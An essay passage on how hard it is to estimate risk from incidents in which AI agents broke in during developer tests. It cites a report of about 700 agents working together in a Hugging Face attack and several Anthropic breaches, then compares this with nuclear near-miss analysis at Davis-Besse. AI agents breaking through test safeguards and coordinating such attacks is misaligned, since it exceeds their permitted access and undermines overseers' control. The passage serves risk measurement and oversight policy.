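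The count of incidents is hard to interpret. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 AI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but they were working together, so it counts as one event. Anthropic's first three breaches all came from badly configured tests, so they may share a cause. The earliest happened in April and Anthropic disclosed it only at the end of July, so other incidents may still be undiscovered or undisclosed. Nobody outside the companies knows how many times AI agents ran without breaking in, so outsiders can't calculate a rate per run. Both companies have since changed their safeguards, so a rate from early 2026 may not apply to later models.

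The incidents also happened during tests by developers, so they provide no data on how often criminals or terrorists will try to use AI for a mass-casualty attack. A model's behaviour in a hacking test is also weak evidence about the risk of an engineered epidemic.

Nuclear regulators get more information from near misses. Since 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme that estimates how close events at American reactors came to damaging the core. In 2002 inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC put the chance that this would have led to core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Its analysts could make that estimate because they knew which safety systems remained and had data on how often those systems failed.

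To estimate the chance that a break-in by AI agents would cause serious damage, analysts would need to know what access the agents gained, which barriers were still in place and how often such barriers hold. Companies could publish this information for each incident, along with the number of comparable runs in which nothing happened. Regulators could use it to estimate the risk from similar break-ins, but they would need other evidence for deliberate attacks.
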